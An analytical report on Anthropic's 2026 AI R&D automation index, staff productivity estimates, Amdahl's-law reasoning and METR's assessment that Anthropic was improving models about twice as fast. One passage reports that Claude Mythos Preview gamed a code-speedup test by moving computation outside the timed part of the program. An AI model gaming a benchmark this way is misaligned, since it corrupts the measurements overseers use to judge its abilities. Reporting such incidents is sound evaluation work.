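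The fixed basket also leaves out new work for people. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the employment study by Wilmers and colleagues, reports that "meta-work" (managing agents) had grown from 10% to 22%. Any further growth after July would not affect the weights. In the invented basket, weighted by tasks, AI leads 40 of every 100 tasks. If staff then took on 20 more tasks supervising agents, all at AL2, AI would lead 40 of 120, or 33%, but the frozen index would stay at 40%.

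Work that disappears after July causes a different problem, because its category keeps its weight but the research agent has nothing new to find. Anthropic could carry the last rating forward, which would keep the series steady, but the series would gradually come to describe work that nobody does. It could instead drop the category, but the share would then change even if the rest of the work stayed the same.

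Statistical agencies deal with this in price indices by periodically updating the basket and calculating one period with both the old and new baskets. Anthropic could likewise draw a new sample of staff work each year, say, and publish both figures for the month it switches. If the old basket gave 50% at AL4 and the new one 42%, readers would know that the eight-point difference came from the change in what people and agents were working on.

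## The rise from under 1% to 26%, and how it was reported

Anthropic's series begins in February 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of the work in the basket, and reaches 26% in August. If each of the 378 narrowest categories counted equally, that would be a rise from at most three categories to about 98. At least 95 categories would then have moved up to AL4 in six months, or roughly 16 a month.

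The rise is easier to judge in percentage points than as a multiple because the starting figure is so small. An increase to 98 of the 378 categories is 33-fold if the starting figure is three and 98-fold if it is one, but in both cases the share rises by between 25 and 26 percentage points.

In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5. According to 东方财富网's *Anthropic披露AI发展指标* (2026), a short item the Chinese financial site took from Jiemian News, Claude did not reach full autonomy in any measured subset of the work. Anthropic rated whole categories, so some individual jobs may still have run without supervision. For example, if agents fixed five of 40 overnight failures unsupervised and an engineer approved the other 35 repairs, the category could be AL4, and the total would not show that five were unsupervised.

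IT之家 and EconoTimes give totals for all the work and don't list which kinds reached AL4. Anthropic's example, repairing a failed data pipeline, has a clear goal and a result that Claude can test. In June, the company still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about goals. So most of the AL4 categories are probably jobs like repairs, test runs and experiment code. But less than a tenth of the work was below AL3, so Claude must also have been doing large parts of some of the work of choosing research directions, unless that work makes up only a small part of the basket.

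The August reading appears to be the latest that Anthropic had published by early December 2026, although the company plans regular updates. Kaplan released a newer series in December, but it shows pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it undergoes reinforcement learning. METR examined Anthropic in the autumn and estimated how fast its models were improving rather than how much work they led.

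### Which Claude models were in use

The Claude models available to Anthropic's staff changed during the series. The company's February risk report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report's claims did not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Research staff had Mythos Preview by March, when Anthropic surveyed them about their output.

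The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI as without it. A month earlier, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. Unless that share rose sharply within weeks, staff believed Claude was helping them a great deal while they still directed nearly everything it did. Their estimates may have been too high, and METR's review mentions research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. But even a much smaller gain would mean that AI can be very useful to a lab well before it leads much of the work.

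The models themselves improved by different amounts across Anthropic's tests of Claude. According to gentic.news's summary of the June essay, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, proposed a next step in a research session that beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the best model was Mythos Preview, which did so 64% of the time. Both scores make the models look better than they are, because the researcher had gone wrong in every session, so the 13-point difference is more informative. On the hardest open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 points, to 76% in May.

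METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated R&D.

A better model could have raised the share, but so could changes in how people worked. An engineer who approved every step in March might have stopped doing so by June, with the same model, after seeing it get hundreds of repairs right. The company might also have built better tools for handing work to agents. A new model would be the most likely cause if the share jumped in the weeks after its release, while changes in how people worked would better explain a steady rise under the same model. The February and August figures are consistent with either pattern.

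### How a steady improvement can look like a jump

The share at AL4 counts only work that has passed a threshold, so it can change suddenly even when Claude improves at a constant rate. Suppose a basket has 100 equally weighted categories, each scored by the percentage of its jobs that Claude can finish from a high-level request. A category reaches AL4 when its score passes 50, and every score rises by two points a month.

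| Number of categories | Score in February | Score in August | Level in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 40 | 52 | AL4 |
| 40 | 30 | 42 | AL3 |
| 34 | 15 | 27 | AL3 |

From February to July, the share at AL4 is zero, although Claude improves every month. In August, the share rises to 26%. The other 74 categories have improved by exactly as much but do not count toward the 26%.

The size of the jump depends on where the categories started. If the 26 in the top row had begun at 35, the same improvement would have left the share at zero in August. If the 40 in the second row had also begun at 40, the share would have reached 66%. Someone who saw only the share might conclude that Claude had not improved in the first case and had improved enormously in the second.

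Real categories would be more spread out, which would turn the step into a curve. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve, with 1% of categories above the line in February and 26% in August, and the whole curve moves up by the same amount each month. The monthly shares would be 1%, 2%, 4%, 7%, 11%, 18% and 26%. These figures are invented for illustration and are not Anthropic's monthly readings. The share rises by one point in the first month and eight in the last because few categories lie at the edge of a bell curve and many lie near its middle.

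The share at AL3 or above was already over 90% in August, so it can rise by less than ten percentage points, however much Claude improves. If most of the work was already at AL3 in February, many categories may have been just below AL4, and a modest improvement could have moved many of them up to it. Claude's role changed far more if most of the work was at AL1 or AL2 in February.

The threshold effect is probably only part of the explanation. A 50-point gain on the hardest tasks is a large change in ability and would have moved many categories a long way. But the rise from under 1% to 26% is not evidence that Claude became 26 times as capable, or that its progress sped up during those six months.

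### What the headlines emphasised

Much of the coverage led with the 26%. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, written for the technology site Engadget, Campbell (2026) sensibly put "leads" in quotation marks, because the everyday word suggests someone who sets a project's goals and answers for the result. At AL4, a person still does both. The line under the headline is less exact, because it says Anthropic shared the statistic "alongside three measurements", when the 26% is a result of the first of the three.

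Reuters rounded the figure to a quarter in its headline. That headline, like Engadget's, began with "Anthropic says", so readers could at least see that the number came from the company it describes. IT之家's headline translates roughly as "Claude already leads 26% of internal AI R&D work", with no quotation marks around "leads", but the article reports that nothing was fully autonomous and that a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

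IT之家 also compares the levels to the grades used for self-driving cars. The comparison helps with the general idea, since both scales run from 0 to 5, but it is misleading at level 4. A level 4 car drives itself within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, without anyone in it having to watch the road. At AL4, a person still has to supervise Claude, which is closer to level 2 driving, where the car steers and brakes but the driver must keep watching it.

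The item on 东方财富网 briefly reports the 26%, the 90% and the lack of full autonomy, but its wording could mislead readers about the 90%. It says that Claude led 26% of the work, "of which" more than 90% of tasks reached the collaborating level or higher. A reader could take the 90% as a share of the 26%, or about 23% of all the work. Anthropic's 90% is a share of all the work it measured. All of the work that Claude led is above the collaborating level by definition.

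Wheatley's SiliconANGLE article led with the three metrics and the slowdown that Dario Amodei had called for. It described a risk that AI would shift from collaborating to leading "by making more consequential decisions", such as which direction research should take. But by Anthropic's ratings, the shift had already happened for about a quarter of the work, and AL4 does not require Claude to choose the direction of research.

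In October, EconoTimes ran a more cautious headline, saying that Claude was "rated" as leading and that none of the work was fully autonomous. But EconoTimes slightly overstated the result in the article by reporting that Anthropic found "no task" fully autonomous, because Anthropic's figure of zero applies to whole categories of work, not individual tasks.

The lack of fully autonomous (AL5) work also doesn't show that AI has yet to change the pace of research, because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR objected that Anthropic's argument in its February risk report missed this possibility.

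### Was Claude building its successor?

Anthropic opened its September paper with the idea of AI that builds itself, so journalists did not have to invent it. The company wrote that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their next versions, and it described its first measurement as showing how far AI, rather than people, is "building the next version of itself".

That description is misleading because it suggests a contest in which every task goes either to AI or to people. The index put about 65% of the work in August at AL3, and that work can't accurately be assigned wholly to either. It would be accurate to write that Claude was helping Anthropic build the next Claude, and that it did most of the work on some tasks. "Claude is building its successor" leaves out the people who set the goals, directed most of the work and approved the results.

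Anthropic's statements about recursive self-improvement differ in emphasis. In a June essay, Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet". According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, Amodei argued in a September essay that it had begun across the industry, and gave this as a reason to slow down. The statements are compatible if Amodei meant the early stages of a process and the June essay meant its end point. But journalists could quote them to support opposite claims about whether self-improvement was under way, so a report that uses the term needs to define it.

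An earlier figure had already caused similar confusion. In June, The Next Web's headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* could easily suggest that Claude was rewriting itself. The 80% was Claude's share of the code that went into Anthropic's codebase, which includes the software that trains and runs models. A model's abilities come mostly from numerical settings acquired in training, which nobody writes line by line. A reader who remembered the 80% and then saw 26% in September might think that Claude's role had shrunk, although the two figures measure different things.

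### Three misreadings of the 26%

The index does not measure time, so the 26% figure does not mean that Anthropic's research had become 26% faster. Claude could take over a quarter of the work without the next model arriving any sooner, if the remaining work set the pace, or it could greatly speed up work that people still led. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a separate estimate from METR that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR based that estimate on changes in the models' performance over time, not on the 26%.

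Gains in staff output are also different from gains in the speed of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to double. Anthropic's staff survey, its automation index and METR's estimate therefore measure three different things, and their figures aren't interchangeable.

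The 26% is a share of work, though it could be misread as the share of Anthropic's researchers that Claude had replaced. If ten engineers each hand a quarter of their tasks to Claude and use the time they save to run more experiments, Claude leads about a quarter of the original tasks, but all ten engineers still have jobs. AL4 also requires a person to supervise and approve the work. The index could be 26% whether a lab cut its staff because of AI or hired more people to direct a growing number of agents.

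The 26% figure also doesn't measure the share of decisions Claude made. People choose the goals and approve the results at AL4, and Claude makes many smaller decisions at AL3 without leading the task. Suppose Claude made 80% of the decisions in AL4 work, 20% in AL3 work and 5% in the rest. With the August shares, it would have made about 34% of all decisions. If the figures were 60%, 10% and 5%, it would have made about 23%. Neither total would show who made the important decisions, because choosing to train a new model and choosing a file name would each count as one.

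Anthropic's paper also counts more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August, which makes this mistake easier. That number comes from the measurement of oversight, where a decision is an action that an agent chose and an automated monitor could check. Anthropic did not use that number, or any other count of decisions, to calculate the 26%.

### EconoTimes on whether AI will beat researchers

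People were also tempted to use the index to assess a forecast that circulated in October. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounted that an unnamed contact at Anthropic expected AI to surpass human researchers at AI research within nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) compared this forecast with the company's figures and argued that the figures could not settle whether it was right. The index records how Anthropic divided and supervised its work, while the forecast concerns how good AI is compared with people.

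The distinction matters because a lab can have good reasons to give work to the weaker researcher. If Claude can run a hundred mediocre experiments overnight for less than the cost of one careful human experiment, Anthropic might let it lead that work, which would raise the index even though a person would do each experiment better. Claude might also be better than anyone on the staff at deciding when to stop an expensive training run, but the company might still want a person to make that decision and take responsibility for it. In that case, the index would understate Claude's ability.

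EconoTimes was also cautious because Patel's contact cited information from inside Anthropic without describing the model or the evidence, and Patel did not explain what "beating" researchers meant. Claude may already outperform a typical researcher on a well-specified experiment, which is much easier than outperforming the best researchers at choosing what to study. EconoTimes added that Anthropic regards the index as an early-stage tool.

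The index is still somewhat relevant to the forecast. If AI were about to overtake people in most of AI research, a lab under competitive pressure would probably hand over more of the work to AI, and the share at AL4 would tend to rise. But a rise would be weak evidence, because it could have many other causes. A direct test would be to give the same open research problems to human teams and AI agents, with equal computing budgets, and have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. Both sides would also need to choose some of the problems, since people seemed to have the clearest advantage there in June.

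## What a share of automated work says about the speed of research

When Claude leads 26% of the work, the overall speedup in research depends on how long each kind of work took before AI and how much AI speeds it up. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, combines these two quantities.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole program will run if they speed up only part of it. The same reasoning applies to a team. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI cuts a 20-hour part of it to nothing. The project now takes 80 hours, so it runs 1.25 times as fast, and no further improvement in how AI does that part can help. For several kinds of work, the formula is

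$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i / s_i}$$

where *p* is the share of the original time that each kind of work took and *s* is how many times faster it now goes.

If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). That is the most Anthropic could gain from speeding up this part of the work alone.

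AI also helps with work it doesn't lead. Suppose the 26% of work that Claude led ran five times faster, another 64% (roughly the share at AL3) ran 1.5 times faster, and the last 10% stayed the same. The work would then take 0.052 + 0.427 + 0.1 = 0.579 of the original time, an overall speed-up of about 1.7 times. If the work Claude led ran 50 times faster instead of five, the overall speed-up would rise only to 1.9. If it stayed at five times faster but the AL3 work ran twice as fast, the overall speed-up would rise to 2.1. These speed-ups are invented, but they show that a modest improvement in the work people still direct closely can matter more than a much larger one in the work Claude leads, because it makes up a much larger share of the total.

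The formula uses shares of the time that work took before AI, which the index may not provide. If the percentages were instead shares of the time people and agents spend now, each hour of Claude-led work would replace five hours of work before AI. The same work would then have taken 0.26 × 5 + 0.64 × 1.5 + 0.1, or 2.36, times as long before AI. The same percentages and speed-ups therefore give an overall speed-up of either 1.7 or 2.4, depending on whether the percentages are shares of time before AI or time now.

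In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic described running into Amdahl's law. Engineers were producing so much more code that human review had become a bottleneck, and staff were generating more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. In a retrospective test, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful, but a lab that stopped human review because of this result would be taking a considerable risk.

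### Compute, parallel work and cheap extra tasks

Amdahl's law treats a project as a fixed list of tasks done one after another. AI research differs from this in several ways, some of which make the formula too optimistic and some too pessimistic.

Researchers spend much of an experiment waiting for computers. If an experiment takes a day to write and three days to run, writing it instantly cuts the total from four days to three. The lab could use the saved day to prepare another experiment, but if its chips are already busy, the new one has to wait. Faster staff can still help by designing experiments that need less computing or by choosing better ones, but they can't run ten times as many on the same chips.

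Work also goes on in parallel. Two teams may be preparing the data and the training code for the same run, and if the data takes longer, finishing the code early doesn't start the run any sooner. But one person can now start ten investigations at once with ten agents, and even if each takes as long as before, the lab learns more in a week.

The list of tasks changes too, because people do things they would not have bothered with before. For example, a researcher might spend 39 hours of a week on ordinary work and one hour having Claude build a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Measured by time saved, the researcher worked about 1.5 times faster (59 hours' worth of work in 40), but the research is hardly any further along. The 800 fixes Claude made in April raise the same problem on a larger scale, because nobody was going to spend four years making them by hand.

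### What Anthropic reported in June

Anthropic's June essay contains most of the company's public evidence on how AI has changed its staff's output. The best-known figure, Claude's share of merged code, rose from low single digits before the coding tool Claude Code appeared in February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. Anthropic considers this figure conservative because its system for crediting code to Claude has gaps and because other software generated some of the remaining code. Its leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

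The second figure is the amount of code merged per engineer per day, which stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then climbed. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the figure counts lines regardless of their quality. The company says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. It also reports that staff didn't fully agree about quality, but that many thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by mid-2026.

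If code per engineer rose eightfold and up to a fifth of it was not Claude's, the code engineers merged without Claude could be as much as 1.6 times their entire 2024 output. They were surely not typing more by hand than before, so it is more likely that Claude's true share is well above 80%, or that automatically generated code accounts for some of the growth.

The median estimate of fourfold in the March poll of 130 research staff was for the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic warned that many respondents may not have considered the possible biases carefully, but found it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff did their core work several times faster.

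Anthropic also reported a more controlled test, in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speed-up of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against reading these results as a speed-up in real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The system card for Mythos Preview, which reports the model's test results, describes the model moving the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores.

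That test fixes the goal in advance, whereas the choice-of-next-step test covers decisions that people still mostly make, and which therefore limit the overall speed-up. Scores on the second test rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 64% for Mythos Preview, but it used only 129 moments where a researcher had taken an unhelpful turn. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points as a result, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

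Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's choice had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two sets covered every kind of decision, Claude would beat the researcher more than half the time only if researchers went wrong in over two thirds of their decisions. Most researchers presumably go wrong less often. A model could still save time by flagging bad decisions, but someone would have to know which of its objections to accept.

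Anthropic argues that research could keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good judgement, because people would spend their time on the "single-digit fraction" of work that sets direction. By Amdahl's law, if that fraction were 9% of the original time and everything else took no time, research would go 11 times as fast. In the August index, the lab is some way from this, with people still closely directing about 65% of the work.

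### Redwood Research on the fourfold gain

Anthropic first reported the fourfold figure in April, in the Mythos Preview system card. Before the June essay gave more of the question, Redwood Research complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what "4x" meant. It could mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which Redwood calls serial labour acceleration. It could mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Or it could mean only that the past week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, even if staff without AI would have chosen different work.

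Redwood lists the fraction of work done by AI as a fourth notion and finds it hard to convert into any of the others. The 26% is a measure of this kind. People may spend a lot of time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear whose work that is. Depending on the definition, AI doing 90% of the work could be far less useful than everyone working ten times as fast.

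Redwood guessed, with low confidence, that serial labour acceleration was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. It thought well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. A true fourfold gain would have cut its median forecast for AI that automates coding from four years to about 1.3.

The wording in the June essay partly addresses this complaint. Anthropic asked about projects that staff would have pursued regardless, which ruled out the most obvious extras. Respondents may still have counted easy additions within those projects, such as a fifth version of a chart. METR (2026) had also faulted an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing.

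Evidence from other workplaces suggests that people's estimates of how much AI helps depend heavily on whether they are asked about speed or value. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about each separately between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates for the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. If speed and value differed by the same ratio at Anthropic, a fourfold gain in speed would correspond to a gain in value of roughly 1.9 to 2.7 times. That conversion is crude, since the respondents were a convenience sample and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had estimated such gains before.

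They had good reason for caution. In a METR trial from early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. They were using much weaker models than Mythos Preview, so the slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in 2026, but it is still worrying that they misjudged AI's effect so badly. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they started a repeat in August 2025 but got unreliable data, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Losing those developers probably made AI look less helpful than it was. The researchers also struggled to measure the time of anyone running several agents at once.

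Researchers can use records of AI use to estimate how much time AI saves, so nobody has to work without it. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer. Compared with the time people actually spent, these estimates implied time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, but only on tasks for which staff chose to use Claude Code.

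### Thomas Kwa on eight times the code

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the eightfold rise in code, which is at least a count rather than an impression, to estimate serial labour acceleration. Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled it. Others at METR disagree.

Kwa treats research output *Y* as a product of code, *q*ₙ, and everything else a researcher produces, *q*ₒ:

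$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}$$

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa puts at a half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the rest stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

Amdahl's law gives a much lower answer. With half the time spent on coding and coding eight times as fast, the speed-up is 1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5), or 1.8, and it can never exceed 2 however fast coding becomes. The answers differ because Amdahl's law assumes that each unit of research needs the same amount of code as before, while the Cobb-Douglas function lets extra code make up for a shortage of other work. A researcher might test five variants of an idea because testing them now takes less time than working out which one is best.

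Kwa argues that Anthropic's figures don't fit a model in which research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. In that model, researchers would want at most twice as much code, however fast they could produce it, because the other work would limit their progress. They actually merged eight times as much, so either extra code is a fairly good substitute for other work, or researchers are producing code that does little for research.

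Kwa used a more general formula to see how much the degree of substitution matters. It adds a number, σ, that measures how readily code and everything else can replace each other. When σ is low, more code is of little use without more of everything else. The table gives some of the results, all for an eightfold rise in code.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
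|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The last column barely changes because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will move their time to that other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to have merged so much code. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough to explain the amount merged. Anthropic could test this by reporting how its researchers divide their time.

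Kwa then lowered the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, with a central guess of about 2.5, to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. This guess assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. Even a 1.3-fold speed-up in other work would raise the original estimate of 2.83 to 3.22.

The main weakness is the assumption that eight times as many lines means eight times as much useful code. AI models tend to write longer code. In METR's 2025 trial, a subset of ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than that. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026 and then to 8 times, although Claude was already writing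 most of the code at the start of that period and newer models did not seem much wordier.

Kwa's other main worry is code that works but hardly matters. Researchers may also write more of it than is sensible because coding with AI is fun. Redwood Research earlier guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. A reader objected that this could be true only if the quality of committed code had fallen a lot, but code can pass every review and still be for a tool that nobody needed.

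Moderate assumptions bring Kwa's estimate of 2.5 close to Redwood's 1.55. If AI code takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same work and half of it contributes nothing, eight times the lines is about 2.7 times the useful code, and the square root of that is 1.6. Kwa's estimate also covers a slightly later period, when staff had more experience with Mythos Preview, so some of the gap could be real improvement. Anthropic could narrow the rest by sampling old and new code, removing every line that doesn't affect what the program does, and asking the teams which of the remaining programs they had used.

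### From faster staff to faster progress

Redwood also estimated how much a gain in staff speed adds to the pace of AI progress. It assumes that the speed of AI R&D grows with staff speed to the power 0.55 and with experiment compute to the power 0.45. Doubling both would make research twice as fast, but doubling staff speed alone would make it 1.46 times as fast. Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, whose size does not depend on staff speed. The table applies this calculation to the three estimates of staff speed, rounded to the nearest 0.05.

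| Gain in staff speed | Speed of AI R&D | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood's guess) | 1.25 times | 1.2 times |
| 2.5 times (Kwa's guess) | 1.65 times | 1.45 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's median answer) | 2.15 times | 1.75 times |

The exponents are guesses. Redwood considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 for staff speed somewhat plausible, which would put the last figure in the bottom row between about 1.35 and 2.1. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* used older guesses, which attributed only two fifths of progress to software but assumed that scarce compute would slow research less. It estimated 1.6 times faster progress for a threefold gain in staff speed, while Redwood's newer formula gives 1.55. The results are close partly because these two differences happen to cancel.

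Anthropic was more conservative about how much staff gains would speed up progress. It wrote in the Mythos Preview system card that doubling the rate of progress would take "far more than a doubling" of headcount or hourly productivity. It estimated that staff gains would have to be about ten times larger than those it observed, or 40-fold if the survey's answer is taken literally. Redwood thought that about five times would be enough, and noted that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implied about eight. The disagreement matters because Anthropic uses a doubling of the rate of progress as one of its warning thresholds, and if Redwood is right, the company is much closer to that threshold than its own reasoning implies.

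Anthropic's public position shifted over the summer. In April it put the effect of AI "well short of" a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by August the company was telling the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Even a measured doubling would not all be due to AI. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which by Redwood's exponents would multiply research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from Claude. An outsider who sees a lab's models improving faster therefore has to separate AI's contribution from that of more chips and staff. METR attempted this in the autumn and attributed much of a roughly twofold acceleration to AI, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

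## METR's independent assessment of Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, a more direct approach than surveying staff or counting code. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. It has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies also give it access to their models.

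METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's detailed summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica also mentions employee surveys. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

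METR did not test the unreleased models itself. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to them, so it relied on internal scores that Anthropic shared. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could turn down individual requests. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work.

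### Combining many benchmarks into one score

No single benchmark lasts long enough to track years of progress, and a test that is hard in 2026 would have given nearly every 2024 model a zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by linking many benchmarks. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a steepness α. It then assumes that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

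$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The index can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that tests taken by other models link them.

METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, and one at 150 would score 73%. But models at 180 and 190 would score 98% and 99%, a gap that a few badly worded questions could hide. The scores of the newest models are therefore the least certain, and the recent trend depends on them.

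METR used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, which let it include models that the company had not released. For those models, it could use the day when most Anthropic employees got access instead of a release date. It then compared how fast scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum commenter who replotted METR's chart, uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year. METR estimates that the recent trend is 1.9 times as steep as the earlier one, which would put the earlier trend at about 15 points a year.

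A ratio of slopes is meaningful only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. The S-shaped curve fixes the size of a point by assumption. If points near the top are easier to gain than the curve implies, part of the measured acceleration comes from the scale. If they are harder to gain, the scale hides some of the acceleration.

### About twice the earlier pace

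METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny gives the figures behind that judgement.

| Basis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
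| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the trend lines. The second row is more worrying, because an analyst who made different but defensible choices could have found an acceleration of only 10%. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence outside the table, most of it secret.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. An earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, raised the opposite worry that Anthropic may optimise heavily for its internal benchmarks and so get a higher score than independent tests would give.

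AECI summarises tests with clear answers, and METR considers the link between those scores and broader real-world ability uncertain. News reports tended to leave out the words "on well-specified tasks". AP (2026), for example, wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

### A single jump or a steeper trend

Mythos Preview was so much better than earlier Claude models that it could have produced the whole effect alone. If scores kept rising by 15 points a year, but one exceptional model added ten points halfway through the year, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would rise by 30 points. The pace would seem to have doubled. To tell a one-time jump from a faster pace, an analyst has to check whether the models released after the jump improved by 15 or 30 points a year.

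Unreleased models help here because they add recent points to the chart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers a single step at Mythos a valid reading of the public models but not of the full set. The estimate was about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card and rose to about 1.9 with the newer internal models.

METR also argued against a jump alone. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fit the data quite well. On that reading, the acceleration was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026 and reached about two times only recently. The chart has too few models to rule out either version, and they differ mainly in how much faster Anthropic was moving by the autumn.

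### Why METR ruled out faster growth in training compute

If Anthropic's training runs had begun to grow much faster in late 2025, its scores would have risen faster even with no change in how its researchers worked. METR had the company's training compute data and was confident that the runs had not begun to grow much faster.

A rough calculation shows how much faster training compute would have had to grow. Suppose it was tripling every year and accounted for a third of progress, or five of the original 15 points a year. To add another 14 points a year through compute alone, Anthropic would have needed 3.8 triplings a year instead of one, multiplying its training compute by about 65 each year. An increase that large would be hard to miss in the company's own records.

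Even with steady growth overall, a single model could be unusually large. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the possibility that Mythos Preview used more compute than Anthropic's usual trend would predict, because leaked information described a new tier of models larger than Opus. If so, the jump might be temporary. dprkay suggested that Mythos Preview may instead have been on trend, and later Opus models below it.

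METR's finding also covers only the compute used to train the models. Anthropic uses other chips to run experiments, and more experiments can lead to better methods.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

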